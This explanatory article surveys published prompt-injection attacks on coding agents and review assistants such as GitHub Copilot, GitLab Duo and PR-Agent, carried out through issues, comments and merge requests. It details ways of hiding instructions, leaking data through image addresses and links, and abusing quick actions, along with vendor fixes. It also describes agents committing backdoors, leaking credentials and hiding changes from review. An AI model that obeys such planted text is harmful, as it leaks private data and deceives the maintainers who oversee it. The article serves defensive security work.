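# Published attacks that use issues and merge requests to make coding agents write malicious code

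## How text in an issue or merge request reaches a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a repository and change code, run commands or open pull requests. Developers use such agents to fix bugs, write tests and update documentation, often by pointing the agent at a request on GitHub or GitLab, which host software projects. On a public project, a stranger may have written that request. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published attacks that exploit this by planting text in an issue, a comment or a merge request. The agent that read the text suggested malicious code or links, committed private data, or opened a pull request containing a backdoor, which is code that gives an attacker concealed access to the software once it runs. Assistants, which answer questions and review or suggest code but leave the change to a person, read the same text and are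 partly vulnerable too.

### Issues, merge requests and who may write them

A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. Changes are recorded as commits, which are sets of edits with an author, a date and a short message. Developers usually work on a branch, which is a parallel line of commits, or on a fork, which is their own copy of someone else's repository, rather than editing the main version directly. They then ask the project to accept their work. GitLab calls this request a merge request, and GitHub calls it a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the stages of the process as branch or fork, commit, open, review and merge. Each request has a web page with a description, a discussion, the list of commits and a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. Reviewers comment there, and a maintainer, who can accept changes into the project,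 merges the work or rejects it.

The text often starts in an issue, a thread where someone reports a bug or requests a feature and others reply. Because an issue describes work to be done, it is convenient to give to an agent. The issue itself contains no code changes.

Many more people can write these texts than can change the project. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists roles from "read" to "admin", and even the read role lets a person open issues, send pull requests from a fork and submit reviews. Everyone has read access to a public repository. The table shows these permissions for a public GitHub project with default settings.

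| Item | What it is | Who can write or do it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A report or request, with a title and a body | Anyone with an account |
| Comment | A reply under an issue or pull request | Anyone with an account |
| Commit | A recorded set of edits | Anyone in their own fork; people with write access in the project itself |
| Pull request | A proposal to add commits, with a title and description | Anyone with an account, from a fork |
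| Review | Comments on the proposed changes, sometimes with an approval | Anyone can comment; an approval counts towards required reviews only from someone with write access |
| Merge | The step that makes the changes part of the project | People with write access |

GitLab's roles have different names but similar permissions. Nick Malcolm's *Public fork MR permission clarification* corrected GitLab's documentation on this point. On a public project, someone who isn't on the project's team can fork the code, open a merge request and continue editing it.

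Projects can tighten these defaults. In February, GitHub (2026) added settings that turn pull requests off or let only collaborators open them, though outsiders can still comment on the ones that collaborators open. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a similar limit for issues. A project that relies on bug reports from its users would lose some of them under such a limit.

### One stream for the task and the outsider's text

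Suppose a maintainer assigns an agent an issue about a program that crashes on file names with accents. The model behind the agent receives a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The sequence starts with the vendor's standing instructions, followed by the maintainer's request and the issue's title and body. As the agent works, the sequence grows to include the contents of every file it opens and the output of every command it runs. The model uses the whole sequence to produce its next step. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the model has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data.

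A database can avoid the equivalent problem by receiving a query through one channel and a customer's name through another, so that nothing in the name runs as a command. A language model has no such second channel. The vendor can put markers around the outsider's text and tell the model to treat everything between them as information, but the markers and the instruction are also text in the same sequence. The model usually follows them because it was trained to, but no surrounding program enforces the boundary.

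An email assistant could in principle ignore every instruction it finds in an email, but a coding agent cannot ignore an issue, because the maintainer assigned the issue so that the agent would carry out the request in it. A request to add a library may be the main part of a legitimate feature request or the first step of an attack, and the two can look alike.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. It is called indirect because the attacker doesn't type to the model directly. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) traces this form to Greshake and colleagues (2023), who demonstrated it against Bing Chat and code-completion services. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists issues, comments and merge request descriptions among the routes for such instructions.

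Nakibly and Babo point out that strangers write the text in issues and merge requests, and the maintainers' own agents read it. Security researchers call an agent manipulated this way a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that an outsider without that authority steers into misusing it. An attack planted in a README, the introductory file on a project's front page, would instead fall on visitors, because maintainers write that file and visitors' agents read it. Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim. Text that tells a project's agent to skip a check counts as configuration if the project wrote it and as an attack if an outsider did, even if the words are identical. By that definition, attacks are rare in practice, at about one in 3.3 million of the items in their census of GitHub.

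### Five preconditions

An attack through an issue or merge request succeeds only if five things hold:

1. Access: the attacker can write where the agent reads.
2. Start: someone or something starts the agent on that text.
3. Following: the agent does what the text asks.
4. Rights: the agent has the permissions and tools that the act requires.
5. Acceptance: a person or a rule accepts the result.

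A coding agent may not receive everything posted on an issue or pull request. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which GitHub called the Copilot coding agent in 2025, works on a task in the background and proposes its changes as a pull request. According to GitHub, this agent never receives comments from users without write access, even though the maintainer can see them. But when a maintainer assigns the agent an issue written by such a user, the agent receives the issue's body as its task.

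A person normally has to start a coding agent, so an outsider must wait for someone else to act. Only people with write access can start Copilot's agent, by assigning it an issue, asking for work in a chat or mentioning it on a pull request. In August 2025, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) stopped treating ordinary comments on its pull requests as commands, and since then it has responded only when someone with write access explicitly mentions it. In an editor, a developer can start an agent just by asking for its opinion on a contribution.

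Whether the agent follows the planted text depends on the model, the wording and what the product removes before the model sees it. This is the least predictable of the five. Isbarov and colleagues describe leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in the body of an issue or pull request, though these models may still follow some of them.

Agents' access rights vary between products and even within one. In the GitLab Duo Agent Platform, GitLab's family of AI tools, a chat agent has the same access to GitLab as the user who started it. An agent in the developer's editor also has access to the local working directory and an unrestricted network connection. For both, GitLab acknowledges that without strict limits on tools, security "relies primarily on human approval". Copilot's cloud agent has more limited access. It can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge a pull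 request, and a firewall restricts its internet access.

Some coding agents ask for approval before they act, and others submit their work for review afterwards. GitLab's editor and chat agents ask the user to approve each call that writes to GitLab, and the editor agent also asks before each terminal command, so the user judges each action in advance and perhaps in a hurry. Copilot's agent works first and then submits a draft pull request, which a human must review and merge. If the project requires approvals, the person who gave Copilot the task cannot supply one. Since September 2026, however, an administrator can let Copilot's separate review feature submit approvals that count towards the required number, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains. This option is off by default.

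The security literature uses a shorter list, the "lethal trifecta", which Isbarov and colleagues credit to Willison (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. GitLab's version replaces the last condition with autonomous action without approval. An agent that can post to the internet only after its user clicks "approve" therefore meets Willison's conditions but not GitLab's. Both versions describe a system's setup. They omit two chances that matter a great deal when judging a particular attack: that a maintainer picks up the issue, and that the model follows the instructions in it.

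### How the preconditions combine

Access and rights are mostly facts about a project's settings, which an investigator can look up. The remaining three are matters of chance. If access and rights are given, then

P(success) = P(start) × P(follow, given start) × P(accept, given follow).

An agent can follow text only if someone has started it on that text, and a reviewer can accept a change only if the agent has made it. Each factor therefore applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, so the factors can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. The last factor is the chance that a reviewer accepts a malicious change. The share of all the agent's pull requests that a project merges may be a poor estimate of that chance.

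The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. Suppose a maintainer assigns 20% of outsiders' issues to an agent, the agent follows planted text in 10% of the runs where it encounters any, and reviewers accept 25% of the resulting malicious changes. One planted issue then has a 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005 chance of success, or one in 200. If the vendor improves its filtering so that the agent follows planted text in only 2% of those runs, the chance falls to 0.001, or one in 1,000. If the project instead reviews more carefully and accepts only 12.5% of the malicious changes, the chance falls to 0.0025, or one in 400. But if the project starts the agent on every new issue for convenience, the chance rises from the original 0.005 to 0.025, or one in 40, even though the model and the reviewers haven't changed.

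A small chance of success also adds up over many attempts. If an attacker plants the same text in 100 similar projects, and each attempt independently has the original one in 200 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39%. With the better filter, it is just under 10%.

Changing one factor can change another. If a vendor strips out the text that a web page hides from people, an attacker may respond by writing the instruction in visible text. The agent can then read it again, but a maintainer can read it too and may decline to assign the issue, so the filter lowers P(start).

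The formula also helps in interpreting experiments. When a researcher plays both attacker and maintainer on a test repository, P(start) is set to 1, and if no independent reviewer looks at the result, the experiment doesn't measure P(accept). Such an experiment only tests whether the agent follows the text. The result is useful, but anyone who treats it as the chance of a successful attack on a working project will overestimate the danger, possibly by a lot.

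### Four outcomes

Attacks described as successful vary widely in severity. The mildest result is a malicious suggestion, where an assistant shows a developer harmful code or a link, as GitLab Duo did in one published case. The assistant needs almost no permissions for this, but the attack has no effect until the developer uses the code or link.

In a commit that leaks data, the agent copies something private, such as a password or the contents of a closed repository, into a place where the attacker can read it. On a public project, anyone can view every branch and pull request, so the data is exposed as soon as the agent pushes its work. Rejecting the pull request later doesn't undo the leak, so P(accept) is in effect 1 unless someone had to approve the push beforehand. A comment can also leak data. GitLab sketches a case in which a developer asks an agent in the editor to review a merge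 request and the agent posts the developer's private login key in its review.

A commit of malicious code is more serious for the software itself. The agent writes a backdoor or a deliberate weakness and proposes it to the project. A published attack on GitHub Copilot went this far. The code is on a branch, so users of the software do not have it, and a reviewer can still refuse it. It could do damage before it is merged if someone ran the branch to try it out. This is one reason it helps that GitHub, by default, holds back automated jobs on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access approves them.

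The most serious outcome is a merged change. The malicious code is then part of the project, and everyone who installs the next version receives it.

This order is based on how far an attack gets into the software, which may not match how much damage it does. A leaked key to a company's servers could easily do more damage than a backdoor that a reviewer catches the same afternoon.

### Agents that a CI workflow starts

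Many projects also run agents automatically. A continuous integration (CI) workflow is a job that a project runs on events such as a new commit or pull request, and some projects use a language model in one to sort issues or review code. If the workflow accepts events from outsiders, they can start the agent by opening an issue, so P(start) is close to 1. The agent may also hold the workflow's passwords and access tokens. Attacks on agents that a project's own workflow starts, such as the GitInject experiments and GitLost, are a separate subject with its own defences.

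GitHub's Copilot cloud agent belongs with the agents that people start. In ordinary use, a maintainer chooses the task and starts the agent, so an attacker still depends on that person's decision. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in a temporary environment powered by GitHub Actions, which also runs projects' CI workflows. Where an agent runs is therefore a poor guide to whether a person starts it.

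Newer features make this distinction less clear. In June 2026 GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue or pull request. In August GitHub (2026) let a comment containing a set phrase start one too. By default automations ignore events from users without write access, and according to GitHub's *About Copilot automations* they work only in private and internal repositories, where strangers cannot open issues. If a project opts in to events from users without write access, only the repository limit remains. Anyone who can open an issue there can then start Copilot much as they would a CI agent, without a maintainer first deciding whether the agent should work on that issue.

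## Text that the agent reads and the maintainer does not see

A maintainer who reads an issue carefully before assigning it to an agent may still miss part of what the agent will receive. People write issues and merge requests in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and other formatting. GitHub and GitLab store this raw text and render it as a web page for human readers, but some of it, called hidden text, never appears on the page. Nakibly and Babo point out that most agents receive the raw text, including the hidden text.

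Hidden text has legitimate uses. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue, and template writers often put their guidance in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display once the issue is posted. Automated tools also use HTML comments to record what they have already done.

Hidden text helps an attacker both before the agent starts and during review. A maintainer who noticed a request for a backdoor would be unlikely to assign the issue to the agent. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, which the security company Trail of Bits published in August 2025, gives this as the reason for concealing the instructions. To a maintainer, its test issue looked like an ordinary request for Spanish and French versions of a web application. A reviewer later compares the pull request with the task as they remember it, and Copilot's pull request did add the two languages. The malicious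 change is still among the changed lines, though, so a reviewer who reads all of them can find it without learning where it came from.

### Where the text can hide

The simplest place to hide text is an HTML comment, a note in a page's markup that browsers don't display (not a comment posted under an issue). Researchers have used HTML comments to get hidden text to Copilot in three ways. The security researcher Aonan Guan put one in an issue that a user then assigned to Copilot's agent. In the CamoLeak attack, the comment was in a pull request description, and according to BeyondMachines, Copilot Chat processed it when a developer asked for an explanation of the pull request. AlgeriaTech's *A New Class of Developer Tool Exploitation* describes RoguePilot, in which the comment was in an issue and Copilot read it when a developer opened a Codespace, GitHub's online workspace, from that issue.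 GitHub documents a filter that removes HTML comments before text reaches its cloud agent, but this doesn't show whether the comments still reach Copilot in the chat or the workspace.

People outside research also seem to prefer HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo searched README files for four hiding techniques and found nearly all the text addressed to AI in HTML comments. In issues and pull requests they searched only for HTML comments, so they did not measure how often attackers use other techniques there.

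Markup other than HTML comments can also hold text that the page doesn't display. Copilot's filter removed HTML comments, so Trail of Bits looked through GitHub's formatting guide for an alternative and chose the markup for embedding images. The filter removed the outer layer of that markup but left the inner layer, which contained the attack's instructions.

Trail of Bits also considered hiding text in image descriptions, which screen readers read aloud to blind users. The company decided against it because an empty image with a long description leaves an odd blank space on the page, which might make a maintainer suspicious. A filter that deleted every image description would also keep the agent from reading descriptions of screenshots in genuine bug reports.

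Attackers can also hide text by giving it the same colour as the background. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, describes using KaTeX, a library for typesetting mathematics, to write instructions in white text on GitLab's pages. GitLab Duo still picked them up. White text is legible, however, to anyone who views the page on a dark background. Web styling can also hide text, but github.com strips the styling that users add. Nakibly and Babo warn that package registries, documentation sites and previews in code editors may apply that styling when they display the same README file, so a passage can be visible on GitHub and hidden elsewhere.

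Legit Security also used invisible Unicode characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape, some of which can spell out an entire English message. GitHub has responded by highlighting invisible characters on its web pages, which warns human readers, and by trying to remove them before Copilot receives the text. The highlighting began on 1 May 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks*. Removing all invisible characters would damage some ordinary writing, because Persian and Arabic spelling relies on one and certain emoji and flags depend on others. Nakibly and Babo decoded the invisible characters they found in README files and judged almost all of them legitimate.

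Long link addresses are the least hidden of these places. A web page normally shows a link's label and hides its address. Source code shows the address, but few people read a long encoded one to the end. Legit Security put encoded instructions in such an address in source code, and Duo followed them. A filter that removes only what the page doesn't display would not remove that address.

Legit Security hid instructions in the descriptions and comments of issues and merge requests, in commit messages and in source code, and Duo responded to them in every location. Legit Security reports that GitLab fixed the prompt injection and a flaw in how Duo displayed its answers. However, the only change it describes stops those answers from displaying certain elements that point to outside websites. This limits what a successful injection can do but doesn't remove hidden text from what Duo reads.

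### The filter in front of Copilot

GitHub filters the text before its own agent receives it. Zhade (2025), in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure*, described the company's concern that a bad actor might manipulate its hosted agents into leaking data. One of the resulting rules is that all context should be visible. GitHub shows the files that the agent's context comes from, and tries to remove anything that someone has hidden with Unicode or HTML tags. In its example, a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot without knowing that it contains invisible Unicode. According to its current documentation for the cloud agent, GitHub also does not pass on HTML comments.

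GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, do not claim that filtering removes every hidden instruction. The rule describes filtering only as an attempt, and Microsoft's training page *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says only that it "reduces the chance" of hidden harmful instructions. The Trail of Bits test supports that caution, because GitHub's filter recognised HTML comments but missed part of another construct that was just as invisible on the page. Any filter that works from a list of forbidden forms has this weakness, because its designers must think of each form in advance.

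A filter could instead pass the agent only the text displayed on the rendered page. This would remove HTML comments and the image markup without the filter having to recognise either. Encoded text in plain view would still get through, and so would white text unless the filter also compared colours. The agent might also lose something it needs, such as the address behind a link to a relevant discussion.

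GitHub published its rule in November 2025, three months after the Trail of Bits test. The rule's wording is broad enough to cover the image markup, but only repeating the test would show whether the filter now catches it.

### The conflicting reports about HTML comments

On 15 April 2026, Guan (2026) reported in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* that Copilot had read instructions hidden in an HTML comment in the body of an issue. The issue also contained a harmless-looking visible request, and a user who saw only that request assigned the issue to Copilot. By Guan's account, the agent followed the hidden instructions and opened a pull request that exposed credentials. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes the same entry point, but it relays Guan's finding without independently confirming it.

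This conflicts with GitHub's documentation and with the Trail of Bits report from eight months earlier. Guan may have run his test before the filter was in place, but Trail of Bits had found the filter working by August 2025, so he would have had to test more than eight months before he published. There must have been some delay, since GitHub had closed his report, reopened it and paid him before his article appeared. A delay of more than eight months would be long but possible.

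Trail of Bits reported that GitHub removed HTML comments from the text of the issue itself, which is where Guan put his. This counts against another possible explanation, that GitHub filters only replies and not the body of an issue. GitHub's documentation could be read that way, because it mentions HTML comments "in an issue or pull request comment".

The filter may also have failed for a time, or covered one route to the model and missed another. For example, an agent might receive a cleaned copy of the issue as its task and later fetch the original with a tool. This is conjecture, and GitHub's responses to the report don't show whether it is right. GitHub first called the problem a known issue and told Guan it was "unable to reproduce" his result. It reopened the report after he sent more evidence and eventually paid him $500. The final reply that Guan quotes is about another part of the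 agent's design and doesn't mention HTML comments. According to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, GitHub published no advisory, which would normally list the affected versions and when they were fixed.

Trail of Bits and Guan may both have reported accurately what they saw on different dates. A project that relies on the filter should therefore assume that an HTML comment may get through. Guan advises projects to check issues they have already assigned to Copilot for hidden comments. An issue's edit view shows its raw text, so anyone who can open that view can check a suspicious issue by hand.

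### Filtering by format or by author

The argument for removing all hidden text is that maintainers should be able to see whatever the agent acts on. When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks against current models, removing HTML comments stopped every attack that had worked. They still advise against removing all hidden text, because many projects use HTML comments to instruct their own agents, and a filter would remove those instructions too. In one project, each agent posts a hidden claim on an issue so that the others don't work on it. Some teams use a hidden line to tell an AI reviewer which language to write in, and the OpenHands projects use one to tell contributors' agents not to fill in a section that a person must complete.

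Nakibly and Babo instead propose that the platform remove hidden text written by outsiders and keep hidden text written by the project's members and bots. GitHub already filters replies to Copilot's agent by author, and it could extend that rule to hidden text in issues.

However, the person who opens an issue may not have written all of its text. When an outsider opens an issue from a template, the project's own hidden guidance appears under the outsider's name. In Nakibly and Babo's data, text copied from templates made up 60% of the items that their classifiers had confirmed as addressed to AI. A filter would have to compare each hidden passage with the project's templates before deciding who wrote it. Membership is also hard to check, because GitHub labels members of an organisation only as contributors if they keep their membership private.

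The more dangerous error is to let a malicious issue through because a trusted account filed it. The owner of a small game bot let its users request features, which the bot filed as GitHub issues for a coding agent to implement. One user hid an instruction in a request that told the agent to award the user a million points and keep this secret during review. A filter that trusted the project's bots would have let the instruction through. The same could happen when a maintainer copies a customer's bug report into a new issue.

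For an agent that writes code from strangers' issues, removing all hidden text seems the safer default. Projects lose less from this if they can put their standing instructions elsewhere, such as the repository file from which Copilot reads custom instructions. Projects whose agents coordinate through hidden notes lose more, and for them filtering by author makes sense if the platform can also recognise templates and relayed text. Even then, Nakibly and Babo advise against letting a hidden note grant permission for anything, and prefer a signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

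### Instructions in plain sight

Filters for hidden text don't catch visible instructions. A maintainer would be put off by an obvious attack but may miss a sentence in the middle of a long bug report, between a list of software versions and several screens of error messages. Maintainers assign such issues to an agent partly to avoid reading them. An attacker can also edit an issue after a maintainer has read and assigned it.

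Concealment matters less when nobody reads the text before the agent does. Guan attacked two other agents, both running in CI workflows, with visible text in a pull request's title and in an issue and its comments. When a person starts the agent, the outcome depends on how closely that person reads the text. The Trail of Bits, Legit Security and Guan demonstrations did not measure this, because the researchers played the victims themselves. Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so their census cannot show how many attackers use visible instructions.

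## Review and chat assistants that pass on malicious code or links

An assistant can mislead a developer even if it cannot change the project itself. Developers ask these tools to explain a merge request, summarise a long issue or review a change, and the tools read text written by outsiders to answer. If the assistant follows instructions in that text, the attacker gains some control over the answer the developer reads, though the developer still decides whether to act on it.

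Software also processes the assistant's answer. The developer's browser renders a chat answer as part of a web page, and GitLab scans comments for commands. In several published attacks, one of these programs acted on the assistant's output before anyone had reviewed it. Vendors have made more visible progress on this part of the problem because ordinary code can restrict what a browser loads. Checking whether a suggested package is trustworthy is much harder.

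### Early reports on GitLab Duo

*Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024), reported to GitLab in March 2024, describes how a comment on a public issue could make Duo's chat assistant leak private text. Joaxcar is the username of a researcher on HackerOne, a site through which companies receive reports of security flaws. When a project member asked Duo about the issue, Duo followed the instructions in the comment. It collected text that the member could see but the attacker could not, added it to a web address on the attacker's site, and displayed the address as a link with a harmless label. The text left GitLab only if the member clicked the link.

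Joaxcar used this method to leak an internal note from the same issue and the description of an issue in a separate private project. For the second leak, the victim had to ask two questions.

The instructions worked about one time in three, but the comment stays on the page for everyone who later asks Duo about the issue. If five developers each ask once and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them sees the link is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, though that developer would still have to click it.

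Joaxcar thought it would be hard to stop the model from treating comments as instructions. But Duo could also display links to any website, and ordinary code in the chat window could restrict those links after the model answered. GitLab could stop rendering links with labels, warn users before they left GitLab, or allow only links to approved websites, which is the option it later chose.

CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) appears to be this flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry dates from 13 February 2025, eleven months after the report, and lists GitLab 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the first safe versions.

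A month after the first report, joaxcar (2024) reported in *AI features reads unsanitized content when handling descriptions and comments* that GitLab's AI features read text inside markup that the web page removed from a comment. An instruction hidden there almost always took over the feature that summarises an issue's discussion.

The attacker didn't need a GitLab account, because projects can let customers report problems by email through the Service Desk feature, which turns each email into an issue. Joaxcar sent such an email, and the resulting issue looked clean. When the victim asked Duo to summarise it, Duo replied that the user had to accept some terms first and gave a link to the attacker's page.

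Joaxcar proposed that an AI feature summarise only what the user can see, so that any remaining attack would at least be visible. GitHub adopted a similar principle for its agents in November 2025. According to Tenable's *CVE-2024-4099* (September 2024), GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.2.8, 17.3.4 and 17.4.1.

### Comments that gave orders through PR-Agent

PR-Agent (since renamed Qodo Merge) is an open-source review tool from CodiumAI (now Qodo). When a user asks a question in a merge request comment, PR-Agent sends the question to a language model and posts the answer as another comment. In *Careful Where You Code*, Amiet (2024) of Kudelski Security showed that an outsider could use these answers to issue commands to GitLab.

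GitLab users can perform some actions by writing a short command in a comment, a feature called quick actions. An outsider who writes such a command has only an outsider's rights. PR-Agent, however, posts its comments with an access token from the project, which may have the rights of a developer or maintainer. Amiet wrote a question that made the model include a command in its answer. When PR-Agent posted the answer, GitLab carried out the command with PR-Agent's rights.

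The attacker prompts PR-Agent directly, so this isn't quite indirect prompt injection, but the tool is still a confused deputy. Anyone who can comment on a public project can start PR-Agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a maintainer to ask a question.

Amiet found that an attacker could make PR-Agent approve a merge request, close it, rename it or change the branch it would merge into. The approval is the most worrying of these, because some projects allow a merge only after a set number of approvals, and PR-Agent could supply one of them.

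Amiet could not make PR-Agent merge anything. GitLab merges through a comment only if the sender also supplies the latest commit's identifier in a field separate from the comment's text. PR-Agent never sends this identifier, and an attacker who controls only the text cannot add it. The separate field blocked the attack much as sending values separately from a database query prevents injection, although PR-Agent's developers hadn't put it there as a defence.

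An attacker could also steal PR-Agent's access token without manipulating a model. A comment could override the tool's settings, including the address of the server to which it sent the token, so the attacker could replace that address with their own server's. Amiet demonstrated worse consequences for GitHub projects that ran PR-Agent in a CI workflow, but those belong with the attacks on CI agents.

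To prevent the quick-action attack, Amiet suggested checking the model's output for such commands before posting it, using a tool that screens a model's input and output, but didn't expect this to catch everything. A project can also limit the damage by giving PR-Agent's token the lowest role that still lets it comment.

Amiet reported the flaws on 18 July 2024, received no reply from the vendor's security contact and published on 29 August. A change in August had stopped the demonstration from working, apparently by accident. By 8 November, the demonstration worked again on the newest version, and the flaws had CVE numbers. Kudelski presented the flaws on 29 December at 38C3, a hacker congress in Germany (*AI Meets Git*, 2024).

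Qodo later said it was working on better defences against prompt injection, due in the second quarter of 2025. It argued that enterprise customers who used the tool on internal code could be attacked only by their own staff. Kudelski Security (2025) described the 2024 flaws again, along with new ones, and reported that Qodo had fixed all of them as of October 2025.

### Misleading answers from GitLab Duo

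Legit Security reported its findings on GitLab Duo on 12 February 2025 and published them on 22 May. Duo, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, answered questions about whatever page the user had open. It read the whole page, including the description, comments and code, so an outsider's hidden comment reached the model along with the user's question, even if the question was about something else.

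In one example, Duo recommended code that included a malicious JavaScript package. Assistants normally suggest packages, which are ready-made code that a project downloads from a public registry. The suggestion did no harm until the developer copied the code and installed the package. A developer who looked up the package first might notice that it was new or had few users.

Legit Security also made Duo present a harmful link as safe. The link led to a fake login page, so the attack would work only if the user clicked it and typed in a password. Many developers would be warier of the same link in a stranger's comment than in an answer from GitLab's own assistant.

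Duo could also describe a malicious merge request as safe. Legit Security only lists this result, but it walks through examples of the package and the link. The attacker's code is already in the merge request, so Duo only has to reassure the reviewer, not write anything malicious itself. The reviewer can still find the code by reading the changed lines, but someone who asks Duo for a verdict may want to read fewer of them.

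A false verdict from a review assistant could make any malicious change more likely to be accepted, including one written by a coding agent. A project that uses both should therefore not count the assistant's review as an independent check if the assistant and the agent read the same outsider's text.

Duo didn't commit anything to the project in any of these cases. Legit Security showed that Duo would give the answers, but didn't report how often it did.

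### Private code in the address of an image

Legit Security's most serious demonstration stole code from a private project when the user asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in a public one, and it worked whether or not the user believed Duo's answer.

The theft depended on how the chat window displayed Duo's answers. Duo writes in Markdown, and the window converted each line to HTML as it arrived, so the browser could treat markup in an unfinished answer as part of the page. GitLab passed the answer through DOMPurify, a widely used library that strips HTML of code that would run in the browser. But by default DOMPurify permits images, forms and links, which are harmless on most pages.

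An image can leak data because a browser requests it automatically, and the request contains the image's full address. If the address includes private text, whoever runs the server receives that text. This works even if the image is blank or missing.

The attack combined this with Duo's access to GitLab. Duo had the same permissions as the user who asked the question, and it could look up a merge request that the user didn't have open. The steps were:

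1. The attacker hid an instruction in the source code of a merge request in a public project.
2. The victim, who also worked on a private project, asked Duo about the file.
3. Duo followed the instruction, read a merge request in the private project and encoded its code changes.
4. Duo put the encoded text into the address of an image in its answer.
5. The victim's browser requested the image and sent the code to the attacker's server.

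One of Legit Security's example instructions gave the full address of the private merge request. An attacker using that method has to know or guess the project's name. The merge request's number is easier to guess because GitLab's addresses follow a simple pattern. The victim must also have access to the private project.

Legit Security argued that the same method could steal confidential issues. In its example, a GitLab employee with access to a confidential issue about a newly discovered security flaw asks Duo about a public merge request that contains a planted instruction. The attacker could then learn of the flaw before GitLab fixed it.

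Legit Security's attack used an image, so the victim's browser had already sent the code by the time the answer was on the screen. Joaxcar's attack a year earlier required the victim to click a link, which a cautious user could refuse to do.

### What GitLab's patch changed

GitLab's patch makes the Duo Chat window clean up links in an answer before displaying them. GitLab (2025) released it on 7 April in version 8.12.0 of the component that draws the chat window, just under eight weeks after Legit Security's report. The window still allows links to GitLab's documentation and to the customer's own GitLab site. At the time, it also allowed links to gitlab.com on every installation, which the developers meant to be temporary. According to Legit Security, the patch also blocks images and forms that point to other sites.

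GitLab's developers already knew about this type of leak. One of their test prompts for the change was to have Duo read an issue and put its contents into a link, in nearly the same words as joaxcar's attack of March 2024. The versions that CIRCL lists as safe from that attack date from February 2025 or earlier, so GitLab had probably taken some other measure before restricting links more broadly in April.

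The patch has different effects on Legit Security's results. The table considers the patch alone, without any other change that GitLab may have made.

| Result | What the user has to do | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious package in suggested code | Copy the code and install the package | None, because a package name is ordinary text |
| A harmful link shown as safe | Click the link and enter a password | Duo no longer displays a working link to an outside site |
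| A malicious merge request described as safe | Accept the merge request | None |
| Private code in an image's address | Ask Duo a question | The browser no longer requests the image |

A list of trusted sites defends well against the image because it doesn't depend on the model. Even if Duo follows the hidden instruction, the browser sends nothing to the attacker's server. The list is less useful against harmful links, because it can block a fake login page on an outside site but not harmful content that users publish on a trusted site.

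Accounts differ on how GitLab responded to the injection itself. Legit Security says GitLab acknowledged the injection as a security issue and confirmed that it had fixed it. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reports that GitLab told Legit Security it did not consider the remaining injection a security issue, because the injection did not directly lead to unauthorised access or to code running.

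Legit Security dealt with GitLab directly, so its account deserves more weight than Techzine's, which may reflect an earlier position that GitLab later abandoned. However, Legit Security doesn't explain how this fix works. GitLab may have filtered out the hiding techniques in the report or added a warning to Duo's standing instructions. Either change would have stopped the published example but left new ones possible.

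### Hidden comments in Duo's merge request reviews

On 1 June 2025, ten days after Legit Security published, *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025) reported to GitLab that comments could steer the reviews Duo writes. Reviews are a separate feature from the chat. A project member requests one by mentioning Duo in a comment, and Duo posts it on the merge request's page, where everyone with access to the page can read it.

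Rogerace, another researcher on HackerOne, found that Duo took into account any comment above the request for a review, regardless of who wrote it. A harmless comment about how to begin each paragraph changed the whole review. Rogerace then looked for data to steal and chose references to confidential issues. Members often link to these issues in public discussions, where outsiders see only the address but people with permission also see the title.

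The attacker's comment asked Duo to give the title of every issue mentioned in the discussion and explain why each one was there. Rogerace hid the request with wiki-link markup, which displayed only a short greeting. When a member with access to the confidential issue asked for a review, Duo looked up the title and included it in a public comment that the attacker could read.

GitLab had closed an earlier report about this hiding technique as merely informative. Rogerace accepted that decision because, at the time, the markup only hid part of a comment. It became dangerous once Duo started reading the hidden text.

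Unlike many demonstrations, this one included a comparison without the attack. Rogerace ran numerous reviews with no planted comment, and Duo never looked up the confidential issue, so the planted comment caused the leak. At most, Duo reminded the reader to check the address. Duo's reviews could also reveal private text without an attacker. Two weeks earlier, *Internal Note Leak From Gitlab Duo When Review Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025) had reported that the reviews sometimes summarised a team's internal notes.

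The April patch to the chat window could not have prevented the June attack, because Duo published the confidential issue's title itself, without using a link or image to carry it out. A defence that didn't depend on spotting the hidden comment would be to let Duo look up only what the readers of its review may see. On a public merge request, Duo then couldn't see a confidential issue's title, even if a member with access had asked for the review. Its reviews would be less informed when a confidential issue explained the change.

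GitLab (2025) announced a fix on 12 November, more than five months after the report. It listed the flaw as CVE-2025-6945 and credited rogerace. Tenable's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) links the entry to the June report. The fix is in versions 18.3.6, 18.4.4 and 18.5.2, and GitLab.com was already running it on the day of the announcement. GitLab didn't explain how the fix works.

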